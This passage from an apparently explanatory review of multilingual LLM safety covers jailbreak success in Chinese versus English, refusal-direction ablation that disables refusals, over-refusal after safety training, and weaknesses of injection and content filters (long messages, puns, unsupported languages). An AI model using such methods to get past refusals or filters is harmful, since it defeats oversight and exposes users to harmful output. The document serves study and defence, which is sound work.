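Good translations can also have a high τ. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One Chinese example asks which American city has the fewest Black residents, a question whose hostile undertone depends on American ideas about race. In five of the 12, the request came across differently in the other language, for instance as less threatening or less specific. Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible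 cause because the sample is small.

### Results for Chinese

Chinese had the smallest request-specific effects of the nine languages. The average absolute value of τ was 0.54 in Chinese, compared with 0.89 in Javanese. Zhang and colleagues show the rates of harmful answers by language only in charts, so their paper gives no precise figure for the gap between Chinese and English.

Graders also seem to have been about as consistent in Chinese as in English. When GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same answers, they disagreed on whether an answer was safe about 9% of the time in both languages. All three could still have made the same mistakes, and human evaluators checked GPT-5.2's grades on only 30 Chinese answers, too few to rule that out.

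The choice of grader can affect the measured rate of harmful answers more than the language does. Switching the grader from GPT-5.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 6.6% to 9.7% for the same answers. This difference is larger than the gap between Chinese and English for plain requests in 2023. A Chinese rate from one study is therefore worth comparing with an English rate from another only if both studies used the same grader.

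Automated checks of translation quality agreed poorly with the native speaker's ratings in Chinese. Their correlation with those ratings averaged 0.09, compared with 0.29 in Bengali, and was −0.02 for one widely used measure of similarity. This is another reason to distrust the automated check that Huang and colleagues used for their Chinese questions.

The study has other limits, some of which Zhang and colleagues point out. Their graders may still be biased between languages, and they tested only models they class as closed. GPT-5.2 classified 45 of the 315 requests as mostly harmless, including one about how to *prevent* criminals from using a stolen credit card number. A model that refuses such a request is scored as safe, even though answering it may be harmless.

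### Counting only requests that were safe in English

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, used a different measure to compare ten models across English and 78 low-resource languages. Chinese was not among them, but anyone comparing Chinese with English could use the same measure:

bypass rate = requests answered safely in English but harmfully in the other language ÷ requests answered safely in English

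The measure leaves out requests that already get harmful answers in English, because translating those requests doesn't bypass anything. The average bypass rate ranged from 21.9% for one model to 44.4% for another.

Chance alone can produce a bypass rate above zero. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to each request, whatever the language. Out of 1,000 requests in English, it answers about 900 safely. When a tester translates those 900 and submits them again, the model gives about 90 harmful answers, so the bypass rate is 10% even though the language made no difference. Repeating the 900 requests in English would also produce about 90 harmful answers.

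Trying many languages makes this worse. If each of 78 languages has a 10% chance of failure, more than 99.9% of the requests would get a harmful answer in at least one language. Repeating the English request 78 times would work just as well, but someone could report that translation can bypass nearly every refusal.

The effect of chance is smaller when the failures are concentrated in a few requests. If 800 of 1,000 requests never fail and the other 200 fail half the time in any language, the overall failure rate is still 10%, but the model answers 900 requests safely in English and fails on about 50 of those in translation, for a bypass rate of 5.6%. If 100 requests always fail and the rest never do, the bypass rate is zero. In general, if the language makes no difference, the expected bypass rate can't exceed the model's overall failure rate in English. Chance alone could therefore explain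 a bypass rate of 21.9% only if the model gave harmful answers to at least about 22% of the English requests.

The best control is to ask every request in English a second time and subtract the bypass rate between the two English runs from the measured gap. Migone's abstract mentions several controls, but it is unclear whether this is one of them. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which appears to describe an earlier version of the study, reports 210,000 model-prompt pairs and 210,000 answers. This suggests that each model answered each prompt only once in each language.

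Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. According to a press release from Welo Data (2025), the share of unsafe answers on hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages. Random variation flips individual answers in both directions, so it wouldn't raise the overall rate that much. But Welo Data describes some models as highly unsafe in every language, with increases of less than 6 percentage points outside English. For those models, chance could account for much of the bypass rate.

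The bypass rate is also a poor way to rank models, because each model is scored on a different set of requests. If one model answers 95 of 100 English requests safely and another answers only the 50 easiest safely, the first model's rate includes many difficult requests that the second's leaves out. The first could then look worse even if it is safer on every request. Migone found that nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of calculating the rate from the same answers.

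The bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, and most of the models shared this pattern. Migone warns that the pattern is hard to separate from machine translation failures in some languages, although the differences between models persisted after every control.

Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data (2026), which sells multilingual training data and safety evaluations and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe in neglected languages. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Migone is more careful in the abstract than the company is in its publicity, where it called the gap "systematic, not incidental" and cited the differences between language families as evidence.

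## Why safety training in English carries over only in part

Chance, grading and translation errors explain part of the measured gaps between languages. For the rest, researchers usually give an explanation in four steps:

1. General training teaches a model many languages.
2. Safety training covers fewer languages.
3. What a model learns about refusing in one language carries over to others only in part.
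4. The model can therefore give harmful help in languages where it has not learned to refuse.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) contains an early form of this argument. It uses the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model can understand a request that its safety training doesn't cover. The main example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a meaningless-looking string of letters and digits. GPT-4 could follow requests in Base64, probably because its pre-training data contained a lot of it, while its safety training probably contained none. The paper mentions translation only in a list of other ways to disguise a request. Wei and colleagues also noted developers' claims that safety training generalises across languages, but took the success of Base64 as a reason for caution about how far it does so.

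The same paper describes a second weakness, competing objectives. A prompt can pit a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, and such prompts also work in English. When a jailbreak succeeds in Chinese, the language may therefore have contributed a lot, a little or nothing.

### Does the argument hold for Chinese?

Llama 3.1 models perform worse in Chinese than in English, but well enough for their harmful answers in Chinese to be useful. On Global MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, the 70B version scored 81% in English and 72% in Chinese, and the 8B version scored 66% and 53%, according to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*.

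The second step is doubtful. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies and found Chinese in 22 of the datasets, more than any language except English. French was next with 19. Yong and colleagues likewise write that most existing safety training data are in English or Chinese. But many of the datasets in the review are for testing rather than training, and a company does not have to use the available data.

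Safety research on Chinese is much scarcer than data in Chinese. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers mentioning safety from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. After they removed irrelevant papers, 169 covered only English and 49 covered at least one other language. Chinese was the second most studied language, but English appeared nearly ten times as often. Most of the papers that included Chinese compared many languages at once, which leaves little room for problems specific to Chinese. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

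The survey leaves out other conferences, unpublished work and everything since 2024. It found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety", so it would miss a paper on toxic language in Chinese whose abstract used neither word. It is good evidence that researchers in this field neglected Chinese, but it can't show what companies did internally.

If Chinese has a fair amount of safety data, the gap between Chinese and English should be small, and tests with plain requests found roughly that. But the amount of data in a language doesn't reliably predict how safe a model is in that language. In a table that Yong and colleagues reprint, Google's PaLM 2 scored 78.4 out of 100 for harmlessness in Chinese, about the same as in Bengali (78.1) and below Hindi (83.0) and Arabic (82.6). Differences in the amount of data also can't explain why some models are least safe in English.

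### Training a model to refuse only in English

The third step is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders don't know which languages the safety training covered. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* avoids this problem by starting with two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other people had disabled. The researchers then taught the models to refuse again, using examples in English alone or in twelve European languages.

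The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the twelve languages.

| Model | Refusals disabled | After English-only training | After training in twelve languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

English examples produced most of the safety improvement in both models. In the small model, they worked slightly better than examples in all twelve languages. In the large model, the remaining failures were concentrated in a few languages. Attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 0.4% in French.

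The paper's conclusion that English-only training is insufficient is fair for Slovenian and the large model. However, the training in twelve languages used twelve times as many examples (34,668 compared with 2,889), so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. The English examples may also have revived refusals that Llama had originally learned in other languages, if disabling those refusals left traces. In that case, the experiment overstates how well English training would carry over in a model that had never learned to refuse.

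The researchers did not test safety in Chinese. The closest comparison is probably with the high-resource European languages. In those languages, attacks on the large model succeeded an average of 1.2% of the time after English-only training, compared with 0.2% after training in all twelve languages.

English-only training also made the 8B model often fail to answer in the user's language. The share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model did not have this problem. General knowledge hardly changed in either model, and scores on the Chinese exam changed by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

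Safety training may also be less effective in low-resource languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that safety training reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

### What a refusal direction is

Researchers look inside the model to see why refusals carry over. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful and harmless requests end up in different parts of that space, a direction leads from one group to the other.

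To find it, researchers feed the model both kinds of request and record the activations at the end of each prompt. They average each group and subtract:

r = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

They do this at many layers and at several token positions, which gives many candidates for r. The refusal direction is the candidate whose removal makes the model refuse least. With r̂ as the same direction scaled to length 1, x as the activations and α as the strength of the change, the two interventions are:

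removing the direction: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

adding the direction: x′ = x + αr

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Then r is (4, 0), and r̂ is (1, 0). Removing this direction from a request at (6, 3) leaves (0, 3). The second number is unchanged, so the model keeps the information in it, but the first number no longer differs between harmful and harmless requests.

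*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing the direction at every layer largely stopped real chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Both interventions require access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user of ChatGPT can't perform them.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a distinct direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because a request is unclear. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. *Minionese* (2026) describes other work that found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing. A jailbroken model may therefore answer a request that it still represents as harmful.

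### Moving the direction between languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages with Google Translate. They then calculated a refusal direction in one language and removed it while the model answered requests in another.

These models use the same mechanism to refuse harmful requests in Chinese and in English. Removing the direction calculated from English requests made every model tested much more willing to give harmful help in the other languages. Removing a direction calculated from Chinese requests made three models comply with about 90% or more of the harmful requests in nearly every language, and directions from German and Thai had a similar effect.

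This makes the remaining gap puzzling. If the refusal mechanism is shared, why do models refuse less often in Chinese? Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless requests lie closer together in other languages, so the model is less decisive about which are harmful. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a request's average distance from its own group (a) with its average distance from the other group (b):

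silhouette score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table also gives the share of 572 harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Model | Complied in English | Complied in Chinese | Separation in English | Separation in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 11.9% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 14.9% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
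| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The results for Chinese fit this explanation. Gemma separated Chinese requests almost as well as English ones and had the smallest gap in compliance. A shortage of Chinese data is unlikely to explain the gap in Alibaba's Qwen.

The silhouette score alone is a poor predictor of which languages are weak. Llama separated German requests slightly worse than Chinese ones, yet complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German. It separated Yoruba requests better than Chinese ones, but complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba.

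A second experiment supports the explanation better. The researchers calculated how the activations of harmful requests that had got past the model's refusals differed on average from those of refused requests. Adding this difference to the activations of refused requests made the model answer 20% to 70% of them. Subtracting it from the activations of requests that had got through made the model refuse nearly all of them. A request's position in activation space does seem to affect whether the model refuses it, even if the silhouette score captures this badly.

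### The study of four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each language, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful requests, and measured how much of the English refusal direction the result contained:

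share retained = (r in English · r in the other language) ÷ (r in English · r in English)

The share is 100% if the two differences are identical, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposing directions. For literal translations, the published table covers three models in four languages, and eleven of the twelve results lie between −7.4% and 8.6%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%.

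The share depends on both the direction and the length of the difference in the other language, so it also falls if the difference points the right way but is shorter. For Swahili in Llama, both the angle and the length reduced the share. In most of the other cases, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so length mattered little. In Hausa, for instance, the models' internal difference between harmful and harmless requests is almost unrelated to refusal in English.

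Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least in these languages. They also found that the average probability of a standard refusal phrase in the models' output was only about 1%. That figure probably understates how often the models would refuse, because a model can refuse in other words or in the wrong language.

### Why both findings can be true

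The two studies looked at different kinds of language. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to languages in which the model already refuses most harmful requests, and they discarded harmful requests that the model seemed unlikely to refuse before calculating a direction. Oppong and colleagues studied languages in which the models rarely seem to refuse. If a model treats a harmful request like any other, subtracting the averages may give a difference in topic or wording, and there's no reason for that difference to match refusal in English.

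Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, examined the gap between these studies by repeating Wang and colleagues' method on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

Results in Belarusian were much like those in English. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%, and removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%. Removing the Bashkir direction had little effect in English, where compliance reached only 6%.

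Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't work reliably on any language. The second conclusion goes a little too far, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 72% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33% in English. A direction can therefore be related to refusal even if it comes from a language in which the model almost never refuses.

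Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model can refuse in these languages, but harmful requests seldom trigger a refusal. Adding the direction to every request would be a poor remedy, though, because it also makes a model refuse harmless requests.

Chinese belongs with English, German and Belarusian because the models in these experiments already refuse most harmful requests in Chinese, and the Chinese refusal direction works in other languages. The African study's figure of under 10% therefore shouldn't be applied to Chinese. The Chinese gap is better explained by some harmful requests triggering the refusal mechanism too weakly, even though the mechanism itself carries over well. This evidence comes from a few open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, and much larger models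 may differ.

The studies also differ in method. Wang and colleagues picked the layer and token position where removing the direction had the most effect, while the main results for African languages come from layer 16 and the final token. Amharic in particular gets split into many small tokens, which may distort the activations. Oppong and colleagues measured directions but did not remove or add them, so their evidence is correlational. Running their measurement on Chinese or German would show how much of the contrast comes from the method.

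### Training on safety data in many languages

Safety examples can be translated into other languages, and machine translation makes this cheap, but a mistranslation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Even human translators did this with two of Deng and colleagues' requests in Chinese. Training a model to refuse such mistranslated requests would teach it to over-refuse. XSafety, a set of 2,800 test requests, used machine translation into nine languages, including Chinese, followed by two rounds of professional proofreading. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains on these requests without outside examples of good answers, so nobody has to write refusals in every language.

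Neuwinger and colleagues used a different method to produce training data in 44 languages. They replaced the harmful words in an English request with blanks, translated the harmless remainder, and filled the blanks with harmful words in the target language. They also filled the same blanks with harmless words to produce matching requests that the model should answer. Translating only the harmless part avoids refusals, since a well-behaved language model may refuse to translate a harmful request.

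Four small models went through two stages of training. Each model first learned to imitate good answers, then to prefer the better of two of its own answers. The figures in each cell are from before training, after the first stage and after the second.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
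| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |

All four models became safer, and safety improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included. Both Apertus models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, but Olmo's refusal rate for them rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Llama appeared to have no such problem on this measure, but its refusal rate on a separate test of over-refusal rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Neuwinger and colleagues judged about a fifth of that test's requests to be harmful, so some of the added refusals may be correct.

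The safety fix causes a large drop in maths scores, nearly 16 points for Llama. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general training examples they mixed in were of poor quality. If so, better examples might avoid much of the drop. The safety figures are averages over dozens of languages and don't show what happened in Chinese.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tries to limit such side effects by targeting only the internal safety pathways that several languages share. Its tests showed no excessive refusal of harmless requests. If refusals in different languages already rely on a common mechanism, targeting these shared pathways makes sense.

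### Examples by native speakers, and translated reasoning

Native speakers can supply examples that translated data misses, such as requests in coded Chinese slang. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* describes an earlier collection in which people labelled adversarial prompts in eight languages and separated harms recognised everywhere from local ones.

Neuwinger and colleagues provide some evidence that local examples are useful in safety training. They compared requests that named local groups, places and events with versions that used generic words instead. The two kinds succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours elicited by at least one kind were elicited by both. A model trained only on generic requests might therefore still fail on local ones. However, a language model supplied the local details, and the training experiments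 don't isolate their effect, so it is still unknown how much better it is to train on examples written by native speakers. Researchers could test this in Chinese by training one model on translated requests and another on the same number written by native speakers.

Safety examples for reasoning models can include intermediate reasoning as well as the request and the answer, which raises the question of whether to translate the reasoning too. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili (2026) trained a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 1,000 safety examples. One version of the training used the English originals, another used translated requests with English reasoning, and a third used translations of both.

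| Training | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | Safe answers, JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Averaged across English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi, translating the requests added 14.5 points on one test of harmful requests and 7.8 on another. Al Sahili emphasises the benefit of translating the reasoning, but that added only a further 2.1 and 1.0 points, a gain that could easily disappear in a second training run or with a different grader. More surprisingly, training with translated reasoning often made the model safer in English too.

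The experiment did not include Chinese or report how often the model refused harmless requests, so part of the improvement may be over-refusal.

### Refusals that fail under attack

A model that refuses plain requests as reliably in Chinese as in English may not resist jailbreaks equally well in both. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* compared the two languages using 200 harmful requests. One attack adds rules and odd strings of text that make refusal less likely, and another rewrites the request as a logical formula. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

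| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Chinese | Added rules, English | Added rules, Chinese | Logic, English | Logic, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.5% | 15.0% | 32.5% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 15.0% | 94.5% | 85.0% | 74.0% | 53.5% |
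| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 3.5% | 99.5% | 92.0% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 12.0% | 99.0% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 66.5% |

For plain requests, only Llama 3.1 8B had a sizeable gap between English and Chinese. Under attack, the weaker language varied with the model and the method. The added rules worked much better in Chinese against the three models that resisted them best in English. Against the other three, they nearly always worked in English and slightly less often in Chinese.

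Claude Sonnet 4 is the most striking case. In English it usually recognised the attack and refused, so it gave fewer harmful answers with the attack than without it. In Chinese the same attack raised its rate of harmful answers from 4% to 45%, and a second set of 520 requests gave a similar result. The model could evidently identify harmful subjects in Chinese, but its ability to recognise the attack seems not to have carried over, perhaps because Anthropic had trained it on English examples of such attacks. If so, safety data in Chinese should include jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests.

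Among the study's ten languages, high-resource languages tended to be safer for plain requests but relatively more vulnerable under attack. English, for example, was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for the logic attack. The researchers suggest that models interpret complicated attacks better in high-resource languages.

The study also tested a defence that requires no training, a prompt telling the model to check its own answer for harm. Against the added rules in Chinese, it cut unsafe answers by 91% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 5% for Qwen2.5 7B. For plain requests in Chinese, it raised the unsafe rate of two small models, from 12% to 16.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 15% to 19.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B improved under the added rules in Chinese but got much worse in English. The study did not test harmless requests, so it's unclear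 how many of them the self-check would block.

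## Why filters miss instructions in other languages, and what else can stop them

A filter is trained separately from the model it protects and is often much worse at processing Chinese. Developers also have to decide what it should detect. A filter for harmful content should flag a question in Chinese about making a bomb, but pass a web page containing an instruction for an agent to forward a file. A detector of injected instructions should do the reverse.

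Even injection detectors can define attacks narrowly. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a free detector that counts a text as an attack if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful. An earlier version had a separate label for text that might make a model follow an unintended instruction, but Meta dropped the label as too broad to be useful. A planted sentence that politely asks for a file and never mentions earlier instructions may therefore get through in any language.

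### How the filters work

The simplest filter searches each message for banned words and phrases. An English list matches nothing in a message written entirely in Chinese. Translating the list helps against plain wording, but not against puns, pinyin and other disguises. It also creates false alarms, because written Chinese has no spaces between words. The characters for "drugs" (毒品) appear inside the phrase for "disinfectant brand" (消毒品牌), where they belong to two different words.

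A trained classifier learns from examples labelled as attacks or harmless. It splits a message into tokens, turns them into a list of numbers h that represents the whole text, and calculates a score:

score = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that attacks score near 1 and harmless messages near 0. The filter then blocks any message that scores above a chosen threshold. If all the attacks in training were in English, the weights may depend on features of English phrases that a Chinese translation lacks.

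Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, measured this effect in English and ten low-resource languages. After training on English alone, their detector caught 10.6% of the jailbreaks, or about 35 of 330. Thirty of the 330 were in English, so if it caught all of those, it caught only about five of the 300 in other languages. After training on translations as well, it caught 97.3%. A more ordinary classifier with the same base model, also trained on English alone, caught 47.3%, so their training method seems to have increased the dependence on English.

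A classifier learns to detect attacks from labelled examples, but its ability to process different languages comes mostly from pre-training. A filter has to check every message quickly and cheaply, so developers often build it from a much smaller model than the one behind the product, and that small model may never have learned Chinese. Meta's detector comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The smaller one is nearly five times as fast, but its base model has no multilingual version. It scored 0.995 in English and 0.942 on multilingual text, compared with 0.998 and 0.995 for the larger one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Meta suggests the smaller version for developers who handle only English text. If they use it to filter messages to a large chat model, the chat model may easily follow a Chinese instruction that the filter can barely interpret.

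Similarity filters store known attacks and measure how close each new message is to them in meaning. They rely on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers and should produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings, even in different languages. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, stored 13,811 English attacks, each as 1,024 numbers scaled to length 1. With f(x) as the numbers for a new message and c as those for a stored attack, the filter calculates:

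similarity = the highest value of f(x) · c among all stored attacks

Suppose the embedding model turned each text into only two numbers, and the store held one attack at (0.6, 0.8). An identical message would score 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A Chinese translation at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, and a harmless question at (1, 0) would score 0.6. A threshold of 0.75 would catch the attack in either language and let the question through. The method fails if the embedding model places Chinese text too far from its English equivalent, or if the attack resembles nothing in the store, which might happen with a pun that exists only in Chinese.

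### Tests of multilingual filters

Alanova and colleagues translated attacks and harmless messages into Chinese, Russian and Arabic with Google Translate and with M2M100, an open translation model. The table gives the share of attacks that their filter caught when they set it to flag about 1% of harmless messages.

| Test set | English | Chinese, M2M100 | Chinese, Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
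| Same collection as the stored attacks | 25.6% | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Mostly attacks that follow common templates | 91.9% | 80.1% | 87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, more varied | 23.0% | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| Nvidia's Aegis set, most varied | 3.3% | 4.5% | 5.3% |

Translation into Chinese lowered the share of attacks the filter caught by at most 12 percentage points, and slightly raised it on the last set. The kind of attack mattered far more, since the filter caught most of the templated attacks in Chinese but only about one in twenty of the most varied harmful requests. All the Chinese attacks were machine translations of English ones, so the results don't show how the filter would handle attacks written by Chinese speakers.

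The best threshold also differs between languages. In another experiment on the first test set, the filter flagged 80% of harmless messages in English, but 38% or 52% of the Chinese versions, depending on the translator. It also caught fewer attacks in Chinese. Translation probably made all the messages less similar to the English store, so a developer who sets the threshold on English messages can't assume the same error rates in Chinese.

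The paper also reports that the filter cut successful jailbreaks by an average of 96% on the first test set. Its detailed results imply that only about six of 500 attacks in Chinese got past the filter, but the strict setting in the table would have let through nearly 400. The filter must have used a much looser setting, which blocks more messages and would probably have blocked more than a third of harmless Chinese ones.

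In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a filter for harmful content in English, Chinese and eight other languages used in Southeast Asia. They trained a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters on about 14,800 labelled prompts. After training, the model caught 97% of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.6% of safe prompts. Being multilingual was not enough on its own, since the same model caught only 15% before this training.

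Existing filters did much worse. Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's filter for harmful content, caught 58.8% of plain harmful requests in English and 49.6% in the other nine languages. OpenAI's moderation service caught 59.7% in English and 29.4% in the other languages. The paper also reports a larger drop for Llama Guard on jailbreaks, but it compares plain English requests with jailbreaks in all ten languages, so both the language and the type of attack differ.

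The 97% probably overstates how well the filter works. Shan and colleagues took their training and test prompts from the same collections, so their filter had learned how those collections separate safe from unsafe, and the other filters had not. The safe prompts also came from a different collection of everyday instructions, which makes them easy to tell from the harmful ones. Google Translate produced all the non-English prompts. The paper shows results for individual languages only in a chart, so it gives no exact figure for Chinese.

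Jiang and colleagues trained their detector to give jailbreaks similar internal representations in every language, distinct from those of harmless prompts. When they left one language out of training, the detector still caught between 83% and 100% of the jailbreaks in that language. But the test had only 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts per language, and it didn't include Chinese. The main result comes from the best of five runs and implies one false alarm among 330 harmless prompts, while the average run had about six. The detector accepts at most 512 tokens, and the prompts averaged about 1,500, so an attacker might get past it by putting the attack late in a long message.

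In the same tests, GPT-5 caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all of them, so large chat models have the language skills to do this. But GPT-5 wrongly flagged roughly 9% of the harmless prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged roughly 17%. GPT-5 also took about 14 seconds per prompt, while the small detector handled 38 prompts a second. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of the jailbreaks, far below the 97.5% that Meta reports for its own test in English.

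Of these four projects, only *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) tested a detector on instructions hidden in documents, such as emails, tables and code, and it covered only English and Bangla. The detector combined a small language model with counts of short text fragments. It caught 89% of attacks of types absent from its training, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless documents. The language model alone caught 98% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 53% of harmless documents.

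Detection stopped only some of these attacks because the system warned the chat model when it flagged a document, instead of blocking the document. Across seven models, the average attack success rate fell from 31% to 21% in English and from 26% to 20% in Bangla. The attacks were built from templates and machine-translated into Bangla, so instructions written by a human attacker might be harder to detect. The results are also a poor guide to Chinese, which has far more training text than Bangla.

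### What the documentation of common filters says about Chinese

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes one detector for attacks by the user and another for instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft trained and tested the models behind both detectors in Chinese and seven other languages, the same eight it lists for its content safety models.

The languages Amazon's guardrails cover depend on which tier a customer chooses. According to AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the company has tuned and tested the Standard tier for simplified Chinese, but only tested it for traditional Chinese. The Classic tier covers harmful content and prompt attacks only in English, French and Spanish, and Amazon's word filters support only those three languages. The Standard tier supports pinyin for blocking topics the customer has chosen, but pinyin isn't on the list of supported languages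 for harmful content and prompt attacks. AWS warns that its guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages.

Google Cloud's Model Armor has separate filters for harmful content and for injections and jailbreaks, according to its *Model Armor overview*. Google has tested both in Mandarin and eight other languages, according to the *Model Armor release notes*, but developers have to turn on multi-language detection. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists multi-language detection as unavailable in Singapore, where Mandarin is an official language, and in Japan, South Korea, the UK and several other places when the developer requires that data stay within the country.

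A wrong language setting can also weaken the check. Until February 2026, Model Armor did not check a request if the language it detected differed from the one the developer had specified. It now uses the specified language, so if a developer declares all messages to be English, it may check the Chinese ones poorly.

Meta has tested Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages, none of them Chinese. The larger version may still work in Chinese because its base model is multilingual. None of these companies' documents gives an error rate for Chinese, so a developer who relies on a filter needs to test it on Chinese messages from their own product.

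### Translating everything into English first

A developer can translate each message into English and run an English filter on the result, instead of using a multilingual filter. Alanova and colleagues cite earlier work in which this approach beat multilingual classifiers at detecting toxic text, especially in low-resource languages. The developer also has only one filter to maintain. Google Cloud's release notes for March 2026 mention a translation process for non-English requests, which suggests that Model Armor does something similar, but they don't describe how the translation works.

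Translation adds delay because the translator has to write out the whole text, while a classifier only has to produce a label. At 100 tokens a second, a 1,500-token web page would take 15 seconds to translate. Translating several parts at once would be faster, but the cost would still add up for an agent that reads dozens of pages.

A translation can also lose what made a text harmful. The mistranslation that turned drugging someone's drink into drinking it secretly happened in translation into Chinese, but similar errors can happen in translation from Chinese. Slang is even harder, because an accurate literal translation can still lose the meaning, as "Cupid quit" did in the test by Wang and colleagues. The English filter would then receive a harmless phrase, while the chat model would receive the original Chinese and might understand it. When a writer has replaced a character with one that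 sounds the same, the translator may restore the intended word, which helps the filter, or translate the wrong character and produce nonsense.

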